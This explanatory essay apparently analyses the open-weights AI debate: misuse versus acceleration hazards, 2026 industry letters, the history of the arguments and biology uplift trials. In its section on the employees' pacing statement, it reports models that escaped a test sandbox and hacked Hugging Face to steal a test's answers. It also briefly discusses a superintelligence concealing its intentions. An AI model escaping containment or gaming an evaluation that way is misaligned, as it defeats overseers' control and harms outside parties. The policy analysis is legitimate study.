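# Arguments for Open AI Models: Which Answer Misuse, Which Answer Acceleration, and Which Answer Neither

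## Two reasons for withholding an AI model, and how to test an argument against each

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine the model's output for any input. Some developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release the model with open weights, meaning they publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People who want developers to publish usually give some mix of four arguments: open models add little to what a search engine already offers, they give defenders useful tools, they make safety research possible, and they stop a few companies from monopolising the technology. People who want developers to withhold the weights have two different fears, that somebody will use the model to do harm and that publication will speed up AI development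 beyond what anyone can manage. An argument for publishing may answer one of these fears without addressing the other.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes seven degrees of access to a model. Nobody outside the company can use a fully closed model. With slightly more access, people can use the model through an application, or their software can send it requests through a programming interface (an API). Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model there, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases the model runs on machines the provider controls, so the provider can log requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer or switch the model off. A provider that publishes the weights gives up these controls. A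 developer can go further and publish the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Most models that people call "open source" don't go this far and are only open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the data and code.

A paper that explains a training technique can be very useful to a laboratory with thousands of chips, but someone with a laptop who wants to do harm can do little with it, because it contains no working model.

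A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or reposted. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, whereas a publisher of weights can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Licence terms don't help much either. To show how weakly developers can enforce them, Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence explicitly forbade.

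The asymmetry is a stronger argument for releasing a model slowly than for never publishing it, since a developer can always open a closed model later. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

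### The two hazards, and what Bostrom wrote

The misuse hazard is the risk that someone uses a released model or finding to do deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. The acceleration hazard is the risk that a release makes AI capabilities advance faster than people can understand, secure or govern them. This can happen even if everyone who downloads the model means well. The main harm people fear from acceleration is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

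Anthropic has withheld things on both grounds. In April 2026, it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. It also redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other AI developers, though a company also has commercial reasons not to help its rivals.

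The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction, based on the form information takes, in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm when it spreads. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a "data hazard" because the details themselves are dangerous. An "idea hazard" can be dangerous without details, since a capable developer who hears that a fission bomb is possible may work out the rest. Model weights are closer to a data hazard, and a published method is closer to an idea hazard.

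Another part of Bostrom's catalogue sorts hazards by their effects, but these categories do not match the fears of misuse and acceleration. An "enemy hazard", which sounds like misuse, arises when information makes an enemy stronger. A "development hazard", which sounds like acceleration, arises when progress in some field produces new capabilities with bad consequences. Yet Bostrom describes development hazards as "not tied to any particular extant competitive context", and includes both technology likely to cause a severe accident and technology that would lend itself to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups or states. A stranger building a weapon from a published genome is therefore a development hazard. Bostrom discusses going too fast under enemy hazards. He argues that a country far ahead in weapons may gain nothing by inventing the next generation early, because the secret leaks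 and both sides arrive sooner at more destructive wars. He calls the border between development hazards and adversarial ones "somewhat vague".

The 2011 idea that progress itself can be the danger, even without a particular enemy, does carry over. The division into misuse and acceleration cuts across his categories, and it is easier to use if one writes out how each harm would happen.

### How misuse would do its damage

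The misuse chain has three links: the number of people who would try (*N*), their chance of success with the model's help (*p*), and the damage that each success does after defenders have done what they can (*D*). For one kind of attack over one year,

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *D*.

The release accounts for only part of this. Its marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, when people would still have search engines, closed models and every model already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with a small and acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large risk.

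The links also affect one another. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers, from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, up to actors with resources like a developer's. Stripping the safeguards from a very large model takes computing power and expertise that ordinary users lack. But a professional team can do it once and repost the result, which raises *p* for everybody. So the number of people skilled enough to modify the weights is a poor estimate of *N*.

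Using one calculation for all attacks would also be a mistake. Fraud is common and each case is small, while an engineered epidemic might happen once or never, so an average over both wouldn't accurately describe either.

Tse and colleagues use a similar scheme, which is some evidence that the chain is a natural way to think. They weigh the deployment environment, the sources of threat and the capability the model supplies against the resilience of the society that has to absorb the harm. They deliberately leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is a fair position to take on evidence, but it means a model could pass every step of their procedure without anyone having asked about acceleration. Their list of the benefits of open weights also includes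 savings in the compute, capital and time that developers need to build new applications. Someone worried about acceleration would want to know whether these savings extend to building frontier models.

### How acceleration would do its damage

Six years after his typology, Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether openness speeds up AI and whether faster AI is desirable. By openness he meant publishing source code, algorithms and ideas, since the release of trained weights was not yet the issue. He thought faster progress was probably good in the short and medium term. He worried about the long term, when AI might match or exceed human abilities, because faster development leaves the world less time to prepare, and preparation may not speed up to match. He reasoned that safety researchers tend to publish their work anyway, so more openness helps them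 less than it helps everyone else in AI.

The links here are the pace of capabilities, the pace of safety work and the time left to react. Let *C* be the number of months until AI reaches some dangerous level of capability at the present pace, and *S* the number of months that the necessary safety work would take at its present pace. A release multiplies the first pace by *c* and the second by *s*. Then

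time left to react = *C*/*c* − *S*/*s*.

If *C* is 60 months and *S* is 48, people have 12 months to test, argue and pass laws. Suppose that a release makes both kinds of work 20 per cent faster. *C* falls to 50 and *S* to 40, which leaves a margin of 10 months. An equal speed-up therefore still reduces the time available to legislatures and electricity regulators, which do not speed up with the laboratories. If only capabilities work goes 20 per cent faster, the margin falls to 2 months. Safety work would have to go about 26 per cent faster to keep the margin at 12.

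Bostrom thought a little more openness would affect the speed of development only modestly, and he gave more weight to the closeness of the race. If designing and testing a way to control an advanced system takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer with a long lead can pause to do it, but one whose rivals all have the same algorithms would lose the lead to someone less careful. The 12 months in the formula are therefore an upper limit on what any one developer can use, and a release can shrink the usable part even when it doesn't change the overall pace.

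### The test

We can test an argument for release against each hazard by asking which link in the chain it would change if its premises were true, and in which direction. If the harm would then be smaller than people feared, the argument answers the hazard, in part or in full. If the argument changes no link but points to a benefit that may be worth the danger, it offsets the hazard. If it does neither, it leaves the hazard untouched.

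The claim that a licence forbidding weapons work makes a release safe is the right kind of argument against misuse, because a licence that people obeyed would reduce the number who try to misuse the model. But the Meta case suggests that people may not obey it. The claim is the wrong kind of argument against acceleration even if everyone obeys the licence, because a rival laboratory can comply fully and still learn from the release. Bengio and colleagues' point that outsiders can adapt open weights to neglected minority languages answers neither concern. The benefit is real and may be large, but somebody still has to weigh it against dangers that it leaves unchanged. Similarly, Bostrom's suggestion that an early superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, gives a reason to accept less time to prepare but does not provide more time.

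Direction matters because the effect an argument cites can strengthen a link instead of weakening it. Outside scrutiny of open weights exposes flaws, which can help defenders, but Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may also use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

This way of sorting arguments is an analytical tool, and there is no established standard to use instead. Özcan and colleagues found no common industry rule for deciding when developers should publish advanced models, and more than a year later, Tse and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to manage the risks. The two chains also do not cover everything that can go wrong. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on harmless data may accidentally weaken the model's safeguards, which is neither misuse nor acceleration.

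### Two invented releases

The numbers in this example are all made up. Suppose 200 people a year try to break into hospital networks and hold the data to ransom. One in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $50 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose also that the earlier figures of 60 and 48 months still apply, with 12 months left to react.

One company publishes the Experimenter, a model that excels at designing and running machine-learning experiments, along with its training recipe. The company kept hacking material out of the training data, so the model barely helps intruders. AI laboratories everywhere adopt it, which speeds up capability work by 20 per cent and safety work by 5 per cent.

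Another company publishes the Intruder, a model with an old design that it trained heavily to break into networks. The model attracts 100 new attackers a year and raises every attacker's chance of success to 5 per cent. AI laboratories learn almost nothing from it, and their capability work goes 1 per cent faster.

| | Neither release | Experimenter only | Intruder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try, per year | 200 | 200 | 300 |
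| Chance of success | 1% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$100m** | **$110m** | **$750m** |
| Months to dangerous capability | 60 | 50 | 59.4 |
| Months of safety work needed | 48 | 45.7 | 48 |
| **Months left to react** | **12** | **4.3** | **11.4** |

Critics attack the Experimenter, and its publisher replies with a careful trial in which would-be intruders do no better with the model than with a search engine. This fully answers the misuse objection: the 1.1 per cent returns to 1 per cent, and the extra $10 million disappears. But the time left to react is still 4.3 months, because the trial didn't examine what laboratories do with the model. The Intruder's publisher shows that no laboratory changed its plans after the release. That restores the full 12 months, but the hospitals still face an extra $650 million of expected damage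 a year.

One fact could settle both disputes. If the new file were a near copy of a model already on the internet, neither attackers nor laboratories would gain from it. But the misuse dispute depends on what an attacker can already get, and the acceleration dispute depends on what a rival developer already has, so evidence about one does not settle the other. The two hazards are also less separate over time than they look in the table. If the Experimenter brings stronger models forward by ten months, some of those models will also help intruders, and the $10 million does not include that harm. The rows cannot be added together either, because comparing dollars with months requires an estimate of how much each lost month raises the probability of loss of control, and neither chain includes one.

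## Who argues for release, who argues against, and on what grounds

On 24 July 2026, a coalition of technology companies published a letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, replied on 27 July. The next day, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. The coalition and Amodei argued about misuse and competition, and Amodei also wrote about China. The employees wrote about acceleration and did not mention open weights, although some of their employers had signed the coalition's letter.

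### The model that started the argument

On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. In blind tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also cost roughly 40 per cent less, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

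Some US officials wanted to act against the Chinese developers. The options they discussed included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with those developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Part of the complaint was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

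Dependence was a separate worry from misuse and acceleration. In a letter of 29 July, Senator Cotton's office warned that American companies were building on Chinese models and that defence contractors were using a coding tool based on Kimi.

### What the companies claimed

Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories when Nvidia first published it, including Meta, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

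The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They give several reasons for accepting those risks, some of which match the four arguments for release.

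| What the signatories claim | Which of the four arguments it is |
|---|---|
| The US will lead by spreading AI into every sector | None of them |
| Organisations can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task | None of them |
| Rivalry among developers, clouds, chips and applications cuts costs and spreads the gains | Preventing monopoly |
| Customers avoid dependence on one provider and control their own data | Preventing monopoly, in part |
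| Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and many teams can find and fix flaws | Arming defenders |
| Closed models can also be breached, misused or fail without outsiders noticing | Closest to "adds little" |
| A few closed models are a few single points of failure | Preventing monopoly |
| Outside researchers can examine open models and develop safeguards | Enabling safety research |
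| Protections should address "real and demonstrated harms" | Closest to "adds little" |
| Premature restrictions may drive innovation overseas | None of them |
| Distillation is a normal technique, and targeted legal measures can deal with unlawful copying | None of them |

The signatories never claim that open models add little to what a search engine offers. That would have been awkward to claim in a letter prompted by an open model that nearly matched the best closed ones. Two of their claims come closest, but neither shows that a release adds little danger. The first is that closed models are dangerous too, which leaves open how much danger a release adds to theirs. The second, the demand for demonstrated harms, would put the burden of proof on regulators, which may be reasonable for fraud but is harder to defend for an epidemic.

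The letter also does not address the fear that AI is moving too fast. Its signatories count faster innovation among the benefits of competition and look forward to organisations owning "self-improving models". If they are right that competition speeds up innovation, that effect strengthens a link in the acceleration chain.

### What Amodei accepted and what he disputed

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei flatly denies that the company has ever advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main concern is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He thinks publishing the weights makes no difference to this danger, since the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its own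 army and security services.

His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may well be riskier than closed ones here, because the developer gives up control of them. But he points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop a terrorist from using them.

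Instead of a ban, he wants the US to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the coalition that open weights widen access, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. He also agrees that targeted legal measures are the right response to distillation.

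Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases, and that tests before release should settle the matter. The signatories made more careful claims, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models, not that defenders gain more. Still, their case depends on the question Amodei raises of who gains more, because helping defenders does not make a release safe if it helps attackers more.

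It is less clear what would happen to a model that failed testing under Amodei's rule. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, raises this problem in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. A government could therefore keep open weights legal as a category and still block the most capable models. That would be consistent with everything Amodei wrote, but the coalition would probably call it a ban.

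### The employees' statement about pace

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

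An accident at OpenAI had made the worry more concrete. In an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a hacking test, as Nolan (2026) recounted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had not published the weights of either model, so a rule against open release would not have prevented the incident.

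The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They don't show that most employees agree, and the signatories' seniority is stronger evidence that the worry is serious. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, called the problem one of collective action in *Import AI 467*, because companies and governments have to find a way to coordinate.

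Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement about pace as companies. OpenAI wrote that if acceleration becomes high enough, at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." It backed both this statement and the letter for open weights within a week. Google and Meta also signed the letter, and some of their senior staff signed the statement.

The two documents are compatible, because a company can oppose restrictions on today's open models and still want governments to be able to slow development later. OpenAI expects to develop a way to do this with "the open-source community". Using it would be difficult, though, because a pacing agreement must cover everyone who can push the frontier forward, and the coalition wants policymakers to keep "the frontier plural", which means more parties to bring in. If some of them can make progress with weights they have already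 downloaded, no provider can cut them off. How serious this problem is depends on whether people who hold the weights can advance the frontier or only use what others have built.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the statement, thought the most illuminating divide in AI policy was over whether the open-weights letter or the Hugging Face incident was the most significant event of that week. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes him in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) and sides with those who chose the Hugging Face incident.

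### Who stands to gain

Each camp accuses the other of presenting a business interest as a principle. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that Nvidia may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic start building their own chips. Replit, another signatory, sells services based on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. Forlini suspects that OpenAI signed because it doesn't want the government deciding which models companies may offer. Mowshowitz calls the general strategy commoditising one's complements, in which cheap, interchangeable models let the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications keep more of the money. He quotes Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who congratulated Nvidia's chief executive on his new belief in openness and said he looked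 forward to the release of Nvidia's own driver code.

On the other side, open models put pressure on the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, and both companies were planning to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. If the source meant Anthropic, this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's denial, but the source named no company. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Publicly,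 OpenAI said that Chinese progress "is not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

I̶t is fair to trust a company's word less when it profits from being believed.

But we can't judge whether an argument is sound by who profits from it, and here both sides have something to gain. Amodei also argued against a ban that, as he admits, would have protected his company from competition. The charge of self-interest fits the employees' statement even less well, since slowing frontier development would mostly affect the companies they work for.

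### Where the arguments came from

People with no chips or subscriptions to sell had made most of these arguments years earlier. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work. Its co-chair Sam Altman made both the monopoly argument and the defender argument in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. He said everyone would be able to use OpenAI's AI, instead of "just Google". When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr Evil, Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor.

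Alexander thought Altman was worrying about the wrong kind of person. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr Good publishes his design before he has finished testing, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on. The most careless person in the world then sets the pace for everyone, even if he intends no harm. Alexander's objection assumed that AI might leap quickly from well below human ability to far above it (a "hard takeoff") and that controlling such a system would be difficult. He conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control easy.

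OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared some of this worry. In an early email that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, but thought sharing was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment.

Others defended openness on the same question of speed. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by predicting how much computing the first human-level AI would need, and said he wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects. That August, Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that people who worry about AI safety were divided and that many were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI in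 a few hands. Bostrom's paper on openness, which raises concerns about a closer race, is part of the same exchange.

The debate had turned to misuse by 2019, when there was a trained model to argue about. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a small version with 124 million parameters in February and larger ones over the following months, watching for abuse before each release. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that, before the final release, OpenAI had seen no malicious use of the versions already out and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. The absence of abuse is weak evidence that the delay worked, since GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. The five replications are more informative,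 because they show how little time a developer could gain by withholding a model that others could afford to train.

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, took up that point when it set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021) argues that some safety research is impossible without the weights, especially research into how a model works inside. It also makes an early form of the claim that a release adds little. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build and well-funded actors could then make their own. This is a reason to think that the weights add little for a government or a large company. It works less well for a criminal who cannot pay for a training run, and EleutherAI addressed that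 case by assuming that the most dangerous one per cent of actors would do nearly all the damage. Even so, the group would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

The later defences addressed governments. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which gathered more than 1,800 signatures, warned that the wrong regulation could concentrate power and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It also noted that people can abuse proprietary models. In a March 2024 letter to the US Department of Commerce, Mozilla and its allies asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk. This turned the loose comparison with proprietary models into a test that an open model could fail.

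Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the monopoly argument central to *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). In the passage LWN quotes, he promised that open models would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also thought that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. A year later, he wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). Meta nonetheless signed the coalition's letter in 2026.

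### People who fit neither camp

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, listed his allies' motives. Some are capitalists who want to protect their investments or lower the price of a product that complements their own. Others want scientific progress, fear concentrated power, or question why anyone should control such a powerful technology. Lambert counts himself among the scientists. He thinks openness helps both safety and long-term innovation, and he adds that it was a good career move. His slides also credit openness with much of the AI revolution so far. He means this as an argument for openness, but someone who fears acceleration could cite it as an argument against.

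People's reactions to that slide depend largely on what they expect AI to become. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that most people who discuss open weights do not really believe in the superhuman systems that lab insiders expect. If AI will remain a useful tool with ordinary risks, it is natural to argue about access and price. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" goes further, saying nobody can consistently both expect human-level AI and support open source. Mowshowitz thinks this is overstated, because one can support openness up to some level of capability and oppose it beyond that.

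Mowshowitz thinks frontier models with open weights "are unsafe and nothing can fix this", since anyone who has the file can easily remove its restrictions. He presents this as a fact about the models and accepts that people may still decide a release is worth the danger. He also admits that open models can be more capable than he expected before they become dangerous. Amodei is more hopeful about a technical fix. He cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he says may make open-weight models safer. If such a method withstood determined attempts to undo it, Mowshowitz would be wrong that nothing can fix these models.

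Alexander attacked OpenAI in 2015 but has since become neutral. He thinks he and others had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who obtained it become a frontier laboratory. Computing power turned out to matter much more, and in his view people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it. He also estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are well aligned (he stresses that nobody yet knows how to align them), their developers would have those months to prepare for a dangerous open model.

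Alexander also sees what people could lose. Someone who runs an open model owns it, while a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI uses a model on the company's terms. He compares this to the difference between free yeomen and serfs.

On misuse, he would wait for a first small disaster before restricting anything. He thinks the public hates to pay for preparation and overreacts once something has happened, so people who worry about AI should use their political capital on pre-emptive measures only where waiting would be fatal. Waiting would be fatal with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. It would not be fatal with hacking, because he expects that if criminals do billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks frighten him more, but terrorists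 have been bad at them. He notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI will make such an attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and he expects the first modest success to cause a panic.

Alexander acknowledges that the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. Suppose that attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and that AI takes one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during that year is *e*^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, so there would probably be no warning. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it doubled their number, the chance of no warning would fall to *e*^(−1), or about 37 per cent, which is still uncomfortably high. These figures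 are invented, but they illustrate why he has to rely on hacking to provide the warning.

Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters to come before any loss of control, but he is less confident that people will respond in time. The muted reaction to the Hugging Face break-in makes him think that somebody will have to get badly hurt first. A ban after the first disaster can stop the next release, but it cannot recall the model that caused the disaster or any other model already published. Alexander's plan therefore needs the warning to come while the most capable model in circulation is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, even after attackers have had years to learn how to use it.

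## Do open models add much beyond search and existing models?

A developer who publishes a model is responsible for the harm that the release adds, so the case for publishing is strongest when it adds almost none. Suppose that the facts about a dangerous virus are already in textbooks and on Wikipedia, that the hard part of making it is hands-on work no chatbot can do, and that thousands of people already have a copy of a similar model. Releasing the new model would then add no danger to weigh against its benefits, and withholding it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool without preventing any attacks.

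EleutherAI made a similar argument when it set out to copy GPT-3, and Mozilla later asked US officials to judge open models by how much they add beyond search and existing models. But the argument depends on facts that can vary by type of attack and change from year to year.

### Six steps for one threat

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step procedure for checking whether open models add much beyond search and existing models. They adapted it from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how much to worry about it. One of their examples is AI that automatically searches software for flaws. Some of the paper's 25 contributors worked for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which publish open models, and many of the others worked for universities.

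The analyst first names the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. Here the attackers range from a lone hacker to a government. The analyst then estimates the risk that exists without any open model. That risk was already considerable, because an attacker needs only one hole that the defender failed to close, and because hackers have long had automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.

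Third, the analyst lists the defences that exist without open models. Companies layer their protections so that a single flaw doesn't open the whole system, run flaw-finding tools on their own code, and pay outsiders to report bugs. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add something. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that a closed model's provider would reliably catch a criminal using the model this way, since honest security staff make the same requests.

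The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could deal with any added risk. Kapoor and colleagues were optimistic, because defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems. The final step is to state the assumptions. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On that basis they judged the marginal risk low.

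They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let someone with no skill make such pictures of a particular person, people had already made vast numbers of them, and plausible defences looked weak. So the method can count against a release as well as for it. It also lets a reader in late 2026 see exactly which assumptions about software flaws to check again.

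Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier analyses of misuse, each of a different threat, against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Most did not clearly assess what open models added to an existing danger. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but this alone doesn't show an added risk if the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion. Its gaps also don't show that open models add little risk, because a marginal risk that nobody has measured could be large or small.

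### From planning on paper to work in a laboratory

One way to measure what a model adds is to give it to some people but not others and set both groups the same task. The difference in their performance is the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves people's ability to complete a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, relative to a stated baseline.

Early trials of this kind mostly tested planning and looking things up. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from 2024, one by Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Both teams used the internet as the baseline, and neither found that a language model significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack. The models they tested are now long out of date. Kapoor and colleagues also thought that information might not be the main obstacle, in which case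 even a large gain in these trials might have made little difference to an attacker.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on trials, including one Anthropic published in 2025, had been very small or short. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

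The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only training was in safety and, before the draw, in how to use a chatbot. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although this virus was harmless and makes cells glow green. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design.

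The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the effect of AI is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI either more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it to about a quarter.

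Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nonetheless found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

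In the misuse chain, this is evidence about *p*, the chance of success, for beginners. It is weak evidence about *N*, the number who try, because Hong and colleagues paid people to take part. More people might begin a daunting project if a chatbot made it look manageable, and the participants with AI did begin more of the tasks.

### How far a null result from 2025 reaches

The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not enable an ordinary beginner to do a virologist's work, since 73 of the 77 people who had one failed. No safety classifiers were active, so the failures can't be blamed on restrictions that an open model would lack.

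The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because the tasks were harder than expected, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

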